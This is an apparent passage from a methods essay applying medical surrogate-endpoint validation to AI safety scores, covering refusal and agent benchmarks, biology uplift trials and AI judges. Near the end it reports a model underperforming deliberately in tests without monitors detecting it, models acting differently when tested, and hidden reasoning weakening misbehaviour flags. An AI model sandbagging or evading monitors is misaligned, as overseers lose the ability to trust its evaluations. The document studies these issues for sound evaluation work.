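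Manyara and colleagues therefore want authors to report the slope with its confidence interval, the strength of the association, and either the surrogate threshold effect or prediction intervals. They also want authors to show how accurately the line predicts the results of new trials, for example by leaving out each trial in turn, fitting the line to the rest and predicting the omitted trial's result.

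A strong association between a surrogate and the outcome can also weaken as treatments change. In advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level R² of 0.98 for progression-free survival from ten trials, conducted when patients whose first treatment failed had few other drugs available. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. By then, more patients were receiving effective drugs after their cancer progressed, which weakened the link between progression and death.

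### The surrogate threshold effect

A trial-level R² of, say, 0.6 does not tell a doctor whether to believe in a particular drug. In 2006 Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed a more practical measure, the surrogate threshold effect. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the target outcome with a stated confidence. If positive numbers mean benefit, it is the value of α that solves:

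predicted β − z × (standard deviation of the prediction) = 0

The multiplier z sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. The analyst draws a band around the fitted line, wide enough that it should contain 95% of new trials. The threshold is where the edge of the band crosses "no effect". A weaker association widens the band and raises the threshold, and if the association is weak enough, no threshold exists.

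*Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value* (Lux, Böhme and colleagues, 2019) calculates this threshold for progression-free survival in a common type of advanced breast cancer. Across 16 trials with 5,324 patients, the correlation between effects on progression-free survival and effects on overall survival was 0.72, with a confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.90.

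Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate valid if the lower end of that interval is above 0.85, and not validated if the upper end is below 0.7. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls these cut-offs arbitrary. For surrogates that fall in between, as this one did, the institute recommends the threshold method, which here gave a hazard ratio of 0.60. A new trial predicts a survival benefit only if the whole confidence interval for its effect on progression lies below 0.60, a reduction of more than 40% in the rate of progression or death.

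Only one of the 16 trials meets that standard. BOLERO-2, which tested the drug everolimus, had a hazard ratio for progression of 0.45 (confidence interval 0.38 to 0.54). Its hazard ratio for death was 0.89 (0.73 to 1.10), so the trial did not establish a survival benefit. This one miss shows how much uncertainty remains around a threshold from 16 trials, though it does not refute the method. Lux and colleagues say that only final survival results can confirm a benefit. When they restricted the analysis to the ten trials that included patients in later lines of treatment, they could not calculate a threshold.

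### How often cancer surrogates pass

Cancer researchers have tested more surrogates than researchers in most other fields, and the results are poor. *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* searched the literature up to December 2014 and found 36 articles with 65 trial-level correlations between a surrogate and overall survival.

| Correlation with effects on survival | Number | Share |
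|---|---|---|
| Low (r of 0.7 or less) | 34 | 52% |
| Medium (between 0.7 and 0.85) | 16 | 25% |
| High (r of 0.85 or more) | 15 | 23% |

Squaring r gives R², so a surrogate in the low group explains at most 49% of the variation in survival effects, and one in the high group explains at least 72%. The data were also incomplete, since only five of the articles tried to include unpublished trials, and those five analysed about half of the eligible trials.

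Often there is no measured correlation to report. *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* examined cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on the basis of a surrogate, and found no formal analysis of the surrogate's link with survival for 14 of 25 accelerated approvals and 11 of 30 traditional ones. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* reviewed 18 appraisals of cancer treatments in Britain. It counted 37 surrogates, and only six had a measure of association with the final outcome. "No evidence" would therefore be a common entry under item 6a.2(a), even in a field with hundreds of randomised trials.

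### Four kinds of validity for AI tests

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level association to products built on language models. Companies test a change to such a product offline by scoring its answers to a fixed set of tasks. They can also run an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. A/B tests are slow, so teams would like to release ("ship") a change based on the offline score alone. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when that is safe.

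The running example is a customer-support agent. The offline score is the share of sampled replies that resolve a customer's ticket correctly. The target outcome is a ticket that stays resolved, with no handover to a human and no further contact from the customer within seven days. Each change to the agent plays the part of a clinical trial, whether it is a new prompt or a different model. Schultzberg separates four claims that people make when they call a test valid:

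| Level | Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The score for a reply is right | An AI judge agrees with human raters |
| Cross-system | The test ranks models correctly | Benchmark rankings match people's preferences |
| Unit | Within one experiment, the change affects a user's outcome only through the score | Score and outcome for the same users |
| Trial | A change's effect on the score predicts its effect on the outcome | Both effects for many past changes |

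Developers usually present evidence at the output and cross-system levels, but the decision to ship depends on evidence at the trial level. The unit level corresponds to Prentice's criteria, and developers can rarely check it because offline tests score replies without measuring the outcome in users.

Schultzberg proves that unit-level and trial-level validity are independent, so that either can hold without the other. The first half of the proof imagines four equally likely changes:

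| Effect on score | Outcome gained per point of score | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each change affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's equation holds within every experiment. But a team that sees the score rise, whether by one point or two, still has a 50% chance of making the outcome worse. The effect of a one-point rise on the outcome varies between changes, and no single experiment can reveal that variation.

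A proxy can perfectly predict a change's effect on the outcome and still fail Prentice's equation. Suppose every change moves the score and the outcome by the same amount, but each user's score is measured with noise. The effect on the score then predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly. The equation fails because, even when a user's noisy score is known, knowing which version the user had still helps predict the outcome.

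These contrived cases show only that a proxy can have one kind of validity without the other. The breast cancer trials are better evidence that this happens in practice.

### A true R² of 0.6 that looks like 0.24

A company that wants to estimate trial-level validity can look up its past changes and compare their effects on the score with their effects in A/B tests. Both sets of figures contain random error, since offline tests use a limited number of tasks and A/B tests a limited number of users. The errors make the association look weaker than it is:

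observed R² = true R² × reliability of score effects × reliability of outcome effects

Reliability is the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences between changes. In the running example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the error adds 1, so the score's reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and the error adds another 0.09, so the outcome's reliability is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, so the team might abandon a useful test.

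Subtracting the known error variances before calculating R² removed most of the bias in simulations with 200 past changes. This correction works only if the errors in the score and the outcome are unrelated. If a team computes both from the same user sessions, an unusually good batch of sessions can raise them together. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected R² was 0.98, but the true value was 0.6.

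### When to ship without an A/B test

Once the team knows the association, it can calculate a surrogate threshold effect for its own product. In the running example, the average past change raised the score by 0.5 percentage points and the resolution rate by 0.05. The formula for predicting a new change from its observed effect on the score is:

predicted effect on resolution = 0.05 + 0.093 × (effect on score − 0.5)

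The prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.216 points. To keep the risk that the true effect is zero or negative at or below 10%, the predicted effect must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points. That requires a gain of at least 2.94 percentage points on the score. The team can ship any change that gains that much, drop any that loses 3.02 points or more, and run an A/B test on the rest.

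Under this rule the team ships 14% of changes and drops 6% without an experiment, so even with an R² of 0.6, 80% still need one. The threshold would fall to 1.85 points with an R² of 0.9 and rise to 4.84 with an R² of 0.3.

These figures assume that true effects follow a normal distribution and that the new change belongs to the same population as the old ones. When Schultzberg simulated a population in which one change in five followed a weaker relationship, 26% of shipped changes had no benefit or did harm, although the rule's nominal limit was 10%.

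### How a biased judge reverses a result

Companies often use another language model as a judge to score the replies, and its mistakes can be more harmful than random error. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good replies and fails 95% of bad ones. The old version of the support agent gives good replies 63% of the time and the new version 65%, a real gain of 2 percentage points.

| Version | Good replies | Share of good replies the judge passes | Judged pass rate |
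|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 63% | 90% | 58.55% |
| New, fair judge | 65% | 90% | 60.25% |
| New, biased judge | 65% | 87% | 58.30% |

With a fair judge, the measured gain shrinks to 1.7 points but stays positive. If every change shrinks by the same proportion, R² stays the same and the team loses little. But if the judge likes the new version's style slightly less and passes 87% of its good replies, the 2.0-point gain appears as a 0.25-point loss. Language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, which is a known mechanism for such bias.

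Adding more test questions would make the estimate more precise without correcting its error. The team needs human ratings of replies from both versions to measure the judge's accuracy on each. Developers tend to quote a single figure for agreement with humans, which would not show a three-point difference between versions.

### 183 headlines

Schultzberg's one test on real data uses the Upworthy Research Archive, a record of experiments in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 headline changes. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The target outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

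The measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. At 10% risk, the shipping threshold was a gain of 134 points on a scale that allows at most 100, so no headline could meet it and every headline went to an A/B test.

The result is not very surprising, because the judge rated clarity and a headline can win clicks by withholding the point of the story. Schultzberg uses the case to illustrate that a measure can be precise and still fail to predict the outcome, and suggests that a rating aimed at engagement might do better. The paper has no real case in which the association was strong enough to justify shipping anything, so its evidence that the rule can reduce the number of experiments needed comes entirely from simulations.

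### What validating a safety score would take

Schultzberg's outcomes are resolved tickets and clicks, and the paper makes no claim about safety. The same method would apply to a refusal rate in principle, but the developer would need to know how each of many comparable changes to its system affected both the refusal rate and the harm.

A long record means hundreds of past changes. Even under ideal conditions, with a target risk of 5%, one in five simulated datasets of 100 past changes produced a threshold that let through too many bad changes. With 400 past changes, the share fell to 6%.

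The changes also have to be of the same kind. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change and shows that pooling them produces an R² of 0.81, even though the score does not predict the outcome within either class, because one class has higher averages on both measures. Schultzberg calls validation across different models the extreme case of this error. If newer models refuse more harmful requests and also cause less harm for unrelated reasons, a comparison of old and new models will show a strong association between refusal rate and harm, even if raising any one model's refusal rate would not reduce harm.

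Developers also hold back versions that do badly on safety tests, so the record consists mostly of changes that passed. This can make the association look stronger than it is. In an example where the record included only changes with above-average scores, the standard correction produced an R² of 1 when the true value was 0.6.

Measuring the harm is the hardest part. If one user in 100,000 suffers a confirmed injury, an A/B test with a million users on each version would record about ten injuries in each group. Chance alone would often produce a difference of four or five, so a change that halved the injuries would be hard to distinguish from chance. The developer would need that measurement for every change on the list, and would have to justify giving some users a version it expected to be less safe. A developer with millions of users might be able to measure more common harms, such as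 fraud or abusive messages.

For an attack with a biological weapon there is nothing to count, and no amount of data from ordinary use will change that. The developer could validate a quiz score against a nearer outcome, by checking whether changes that raise the score also raise people's success in a human uplift trial. That would still leave the link between the uplift trial and an attack without evidence. Under item 6a.2(a), an honest entry for such a quiz might read:

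> We know of no study that compares changes in this quiz score with changes in the number of attacks or in what people can do in a laboratory. We expect a link because an attacker who lacks this knowledge could get it from the model. Experts have checked that the answer key is correct, but this does not show that a model with a lower score is safer.

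## How well AI safety measures have been validated

The entry under item 6a.2(a) would begin with the same line for most AI safety measures, because no published study appears to compare changes in their scores with changes in the harm.

A developer can still report other evidence about a safety test whose scores have not been validated against harm. During 2026, researchers checked whether the items in some safety tests measure a single property, and whether different tests rank models' safety similarly. They also ran trials to see whether people who use a high-scoring model do better at a task. These studies don't validate a score against harm, but a poor result is a reason to give the score less weight.

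### Refusal tests

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, compares language models on five safety datasets. Four of the datasets could plausibly measure whether a model declines dangerous requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used the results of 81 models to check whether they do.

In three of the four datasets, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Researchers call such a test saturated. It may still identify a weak model, but it can no longer distinguish between strong ones. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, still distinguished between strong models. The analysis covered 398 of its items. Of these, 199 are direct requests for something harmful, 99 contain the request within a longer passage, and 100 are requests for copyrighted text. Two language models graded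 each reply, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave the top mark.

If a single tendency to refuse lies behind the HarmBench score, one number per model should be enough to predict which items that model passes. Exam researchers test such claims with item response theory. Its usual formula is:

P(model i passes item j) = σ(aⱼ × (θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's tendency to refuse, bⱼ is the difficulty of the item, and aⱼ is how sharply the item separates models above and below that difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Stewart and colleagues compared versions that give each model one value of θ with a version that gives it three, one for each type of request. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted each version to the rest and checked how well it predicted the hidden ones.

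The best one-number version gave the responses that occurred an average probability of 72%, compared with 77% for the three-number version. (These are geometric averages, converted from the published prediction errors of 0.322 and 0.258.) The three-number version did better in all five repetitions.

Copyright seems to account for much of the difference. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. Without the copyright items, the average probabilities were 75% for one number and 76% for two. Using two numbers was still better every time, but the gain was small, and the estimated correlation between direct and contextual refusal was 0.785. For a reader interested in dangerous requests, including copyright items in the average is therefore a bigger concern than combining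 the other two types.

Averaging can also distort comparisons between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability still had different pass rates on 13 items. When Stewart and colleagues scored the three types of request separately, only one item still differed. They caution that separate scores can also hide real differences between developers, and their comparison covered only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. HELM also does not use HarmBench's original grading method, which might produce a different pattern.

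A developer with a HarmBench score could truthfully write that the score averages several related behaviours, one of which is mostly about memorisation. The developer would also have to write that the score's link to misuse is untested, because the analysis used only replies to test prompts.

### Agent tests

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. In AgentHarm, the model receives harmful tasks, and its score depends on how much of each task it completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has planted in the material it reads.

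R-Judge has a problem with its headline score, F1, which combines two rates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results had a lower F1, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. o3-mini had an F1 of only 0.702, although it correctly recognised 97% of the safe records.

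Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A developer that reports R-Judge results should publish both success rates, or at least put the 0.690 baseline beside its own F1.

AgentHarm gives an agent that tries to do harm and fails the same credit as one that refuses. Among the 18 models that completed the three most widely run tests, the small model Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89. It was the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge, succeeding on only 4% of them. Its good AgentHarm score may reflect refusals, incompetence or both. If incompetence explains it, a more capable version that was equally willing to help would get a worse score.

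The three tests ranked the 18 models in different orders. Wang and colleagues do not treat this as a fault in any of the tests, since they measure different behaviours, but one agent-safety score cannot replace another. Small samples can also suggest patterns that are not there. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records tended to have worse AgentHarm scores (rank correlation −0.64), but across all 18 the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A developer that compares its last few releases has a sample about as small.

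An older worry is that safety tests mostly measure general ability. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability, and found that many of the safety scores rose with capability. They warned of "safetywashing", in which developers present capability gains as progress on safety.

The 2026 results are more mixed. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge, but at only 0.16 with the recognition of safe records. Wang and colleagues also tested whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, more knowledgeable ones did worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but this weakened to −0.16 when the group grew to 40. It therefore makes sense to check each test separately for safetywashing.

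After adjusting for knowledge, the strongest correlation was between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests. Wang and colleagues combined these requests with three known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Across 19 models, the correlation was 0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Some agreement is expected because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The estimate excludes two models that could not complete AgentHarm. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would include zero.

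The developer can report this agreement as evidence that AgentHarm measures harmful compliance, but not as evidence about harm in use, because Wang and colleagues say that none of their outside measures estimates that harm.

### Biology scores and 153 novices

By early 2025, language models were outscoring specialists on written biology tests. The evaluation group METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unknown whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

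*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest human uplift trial so far in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each participant was in.

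The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded, a ratio of 0.79 with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group came closest to a clear benefit in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059).

The null result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because it rests on only nine successes across both groups. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A separate panel of forecasters and experts predicted 12% and 27%. In both cases, AI would slightly more than double the success rate, and the confidence interval still includes an effect of that size. The trial does rule out the predicted success rates themselves, since few novices in either group finished.

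Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These analyses are more sensitive than the main comparison, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

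The trial is also an incomplete test of the quiz scores, because it compared people with and without AI, not models with high and low scores. Researchers would have to repeat it with many models to learn whether a higher quiz score predicts more uplift. The trial is still good evidence against the cruder inference that a model which beats experts on written tests will let beginners do expert work.

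Part of the shortfall came from the models' own mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Poor hand skills may therefore have been a smaller obstacle than the original count suggested.

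Nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. As of November 2026, they still described such trials as future work, so a developer cannot use the 2025 result to reassure readers about a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating that result as a worst-case estimate.

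The benefit of AI is much easier to see in tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). A commentary on the study, *Novice Uplift?*, gives accuracies of about 17% with AI and 5% without, so most answers were still wrong. Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. The two trials differ too much for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that screen-based tests can overstate what novices achieve in a laboratory.

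Even if a trial found a large effect on laboratory skill, experts would still have to judge how much that effect raises the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the 2025 result and one another's forecasts. This agreement is useful information, but it doesn't measure the outcome itself.

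### Health advice

A trial of medical advice shows more clearly how much a model's own score can differ from its users' results. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

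| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out details the model needed, or failed to pick out the right suggestion from its reply. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients had predicted these failures.

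This trial is stronger evidence against the proxy than the biology trial, because it had far more participants and enough of them succeeded to allow a comparison between groups. If a developer had offered the 94.9% as a sign that the public would get better advice, the trial's results would have contradicted that claim, at least for these three models from 2024. The results may not hold for current models, which may ask better questions when a user leaves something out.

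The participants were also acting out a scenario, and the trial measured their decisions rather than their health. Someone in real pain may describe the symptoms more carefully, or may panic and describe them worse.

### Valid in which setting?

Item 6a.2(b) covers whether the evidence for a surrogate comes from the setting in which the trial uses it, for example the same intervention, disease and population. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of progression-free survival, which found that its validity as a surrogate for overall survival varied with the treatment and the cancer's site and stage. Similarly, the amount of weight a person must lose to reduce the risk of illness or death depends on age, starting weight and existing complications.

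For AI, the setting includes the model version, the safeguards around it, the users, the task and the grader, and a change in any of them can change the result. For example, in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested how several versions of OpenAI's model responded to requests for help with evading screening. An early version with the outer layer of safety filters switched off rarely refused, while versions with the full safeguards of the public product refused every time. A refusal rate reported without describing the safeguards could therefore have been close to zero or 100%.

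The choice of grader also matters. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI judge's rating of how an agent worked predicts a result that neither the agent nor the judge could see. The agents wrote software tests for known bugs, and the hidden result was whether each test responded correctly once the bug was fixed. For each of the 1,255 attempts, the team already knew whether the test ran and what it had cost to produce.

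Five judges rated the same attempts. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, improved the prediction by 0.050 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the four smaller judges produced a clear improvement. Validating the largest judge would therefore provide little evidence about scores from a smaller one. Yan and colleagues also trained each prediction on six software projects and tested it on a seventh, which directly tests whether validity carries over to a new setting. Their outcome is software quality, but developers could use the same design for any harm they can record.

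AI developers also face a problem that drug makers do not, because they can train a model until it passes the test used to judge it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a cycle of jailbreak testing and repair, after which the company checks that the model resists attacks found in earlier rounds. Repairing known weaknesses is sensible and benefits users, but the model's score on them afterwards is a poor guide to weaknesses that nobody has found.

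The same thing happened on a small scale in SecureBio's assessment. After SecureBio reported the missing refusals, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. SecureBio's summary does not describe how OpenAI made the change, and new requests on the same subject would be needed to show whether the fix worked beyond that test. Developers should report which tests they used to find and fix problems, and keep those scores separate from results on requests the model's trainers had never seen.

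Training towards a test also speeds up saturation, which makes validation harder. If every version scores 93%, there is almost no variation in the score to compare with changes in harm. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50. Averaging over three jailbreaks left no model with a perfect score, and the correlation rose to 0.72. A saturated test can hide a real association, so a weak correlation from such a test should not count as evidence against the proxy.

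Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A score would then measure how the model behaves in tests, and adding similar questions would only measure that more precisely. OpenAI reports that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform deliberately in tests, it could do so without monitors detecting it. This does not establish that the model underperforms in ordinary tests, where nobody pushes it to, but it does mean that developers should not assume that models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

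One response is to make the test resemble real work. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are much closer to actual use than invented prompts are, though only to use inside OpenAI. A flag is still a proxy, because someone has to confirm that the behaviour was harmful. OpenAI also reports that the new model is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended on that reasoning, part of the drop could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. Having people check unflagged tasks from both models would help show how much misbehaviour the flags missed in each.

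Finally, evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. A surrogate validated for a drug can lose its validity when other treatments improve, as progression-free survival did in colorectal cancer, but the drug itself remains the same molecule. The novice trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. An entry under 6a.2(b) therefore needs the date and model version for both the evidence and the reported score.

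### A five-grade scale

Readers of a long system card need a quick way to compare the evidence behind its scores. The scale below is a new proposal and not part of CONSORT-Surrogate. It builds on the three levels of evidence that health agencies use, distinguishes between evidence gathered in the same setting and evidence gathered elsewhere, and adds a grade for proxies that have failed.

| Grade | What the developer must be able to show | Medical example |
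|---|---|---|
| Predicts effects here | Across many changes in this setting, the effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome | Blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke, in trials of well-studied drug classes |
| Predicts effects elsewhere | The same, but in a different setting | Blood pressure in a trial of renal denervation |
| Correlates only | Cases with better scores tend to have better outcomes | Parathyroid hormone and death |
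| Judged plausible | Named experts give a reason to expect a link | A surrogate supported only by a biological mechanism |
| Contradicted | A study able to detect a useful link found none, or found the reverse | Suppression of irregular heartbeats, which increased deaths |

Each grade applies to a specific combination of score, outcome and setting. The same score can have a higher grade for a nearby outcome than for the harm itself, as AgentHarm does in the next table.

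| Measure | Outcome | Grade in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench refusal rate | Harm from misuse | Judged plausible | No outcome data, and the score mixes several behaviours |
| R-Judge F1 | Harm done by agents | Judged plausible | No outcome data, and a constant answer beats five models |
| AgentHarm score | Compliance with jailbreak prompts | Correlates only | Correlation of 0.72 across 19 models |
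| AgentHarm score | Harm done by agents | Judged plausible | No outcome data |
| Biology quiz and troubleshooting scores | Novices' success in a laboratory | Judged plausible | One trial with no significant difference and a wide interval |
| Result of a human uplift trial | Biological attack | Judged plausible | Forecasts only |
| Chatbot's accuracy on medical scenarios | Better decisions by its users | Contradicted for three 2024 models | 94.9% alone, below 34.5% with users |
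| Large AI judge's rating of an agent's work | Hidden check of software tests | Correlates only | Small improvement over known results and cost |

None of these measures reaches either of the top two grades. The grade for the biology scores is the most debatable. They are graded "judged plausible" rather than "contradicted" because the 2025 trial could easily have missed a doubling of success, so it does not meet the condition for "contradicted". Someone who gives the trial more weight could disagree. The entry should still mention the trial, because the grade alone would hide the only direct evidence.

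The grade "judged plausible" could become a formality, because so many measures share it and developers can easily find someone on their own staff who believes in a test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing what one of its biology tests measures as "a useful proxy" for a capability that could lead to dangerous research. OpenAI acknowledges that the test is a stand-in, but the only support it gives in the quoted passage is its own belief. To earn the grade, a developer should name the experts, state whether they work for the company and give their reasons, so that other specialists can dispute those reasons.

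"Contradicted" comes last in the table, but a score with that grade is better understood than one that nobody has tested. Developers may be tempted to avoid validation studies if a bad result lowers the grade. To counter this, the entry should show the study's date and size beside the grade, and developers should be able to rerun the study after improving their model.

Some developers could use records they already hold to raise the validation grade of a refusal rate. They could divide misuse into categories such as fraud, harassment and malware, and check whether the categories with more test failures also have more confirmed harm per thousand real requests. A clear pattern would justify the grade "correlates only", but would not show that raising the refusal rate reduces harm.

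## Setting thresholds and test size before the results are known

Evidence that a proxy is valid counts for less if the developer picked the proxy, or decided what a good score was, after seeing the results. SPIRIT-Surrogate deals with this problem in trials through the protocol, where investigators have to name the surrogate, justify it and link it to a target outcome before they know whether the treatment improves the surrogate.

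### The nine protocol items

| SPIRIT-Surrogate item | What the protocol must state | Counterpart in CONSORT-Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | That the primary outcome is a surrogate, and for which target outcome | 1b.1 and 2.1 |
| 12.1 | Why the trial will use a surrogate | 6a.1 |
| 12.2 | Which other surrogates the team considered, and why it chose this one | None |
| 12.3 | Evidence, or lack of it, that the surrogate is valid, in general and in this setting | 6a.2 |
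| 14.1 | Whether the sample size will rest on a surrogate effect large enough to predict benefit | 7a.1 |
| 20b.1 | Plans to verify the findings on the target outcome | 22.3 |
| 22.1 | Whether the design can capture the potential harms | 22.2 |
| 26a.1 | Whether and how participants will learn about the surrogate before they enrol | 26.1 |
| 31c.1 | Access to the data, if the trial will collect both surrogate and target outcome | 26.2 |

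Only item 12.2 has no counterpart in the checklist for finished reports. Manyara and colleagues included it to discourage cherry-picking. Their example is the childhood obesity trial, which relied on body mass index alone. The team had considered blood pressure and a blood-sugar test, but health records often lacked them and families might have had to pay. The team also ruled out activity trackers and diet questionnaires because of the cost, and worried that extra assessments would put families off. A reader of the protocol can see that none of these reasons concerns how well body mass index predicts disease.

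Cherry-picking is easier with AI because another test costs little. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template in which researchers disclose how many prompt versions they explored, which models they tried and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. In its example, a researcher tries fifteen prompts before settling on one, which may be legitimate. But if fifteen independent tests each had a 5% chance of showing an improvement that wasn't there, there would be a 54% chance that at least one did. A developer's version of item 12.2 should therefore list the tests the developer ran and dropped as well as those it only considered.

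The protocol should also state what a trial will be too small to detect. To illustrate item 22.1, Manyara and colleagues quote investigators who warned that 200 infants might be too few to show a difference in the side effects of vancomycin, an antibiotic, because they are uncommon. For item 26a.1, they found no published protocol to quote, so they adapted one.

### Forty metres in six minutes

Item 14.1, like item 7a.1 for finished reports, covers the size of the trial. Its example comes from a trial of neladenoson bialanate in people with a form of heart failure. The surrogate was the distance a patient could walk in six minutes, and the investigators planned the trial around a gain of 40 metres, with a standard deviation of 80 metres between patients.

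The investigators based the 40-metre figure partly on an analysis of earlier trials in pulmonary arterial hypertension, a disease of the lung arteries, because nobody had done such an analysis for their own patients. The trial's steering committee also agreed on the figure. The investigators called it a "minimal clinically important improvement", but Manyara and colleagues prefer "surrogate threshold effect", which fits the analysis behind it.

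For a simple trial with two groups, the usual calculation is:

patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the planned size. Detecting a difference of 40 metres requires 63 patients per group, and halving that difference to 20 metres raises the number to about 250.

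In a trial with 63 patients per group, an observed gain of 28 metres would be statistically significant, although it is well short of the 40 metres that predicts a benefit. For the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 40 metres, the observed gain would have to be about 68. The protocol therefore needs to state whether success means showing a gain above zero or above the 40-metre threshold. *Endless Journey of Adenosine Signaling in Cardioprotective Mechanism of Conditioning Techniques* reports that neladenoson's heart failure trials found no significant improvement, so the distinction did not matter for them.

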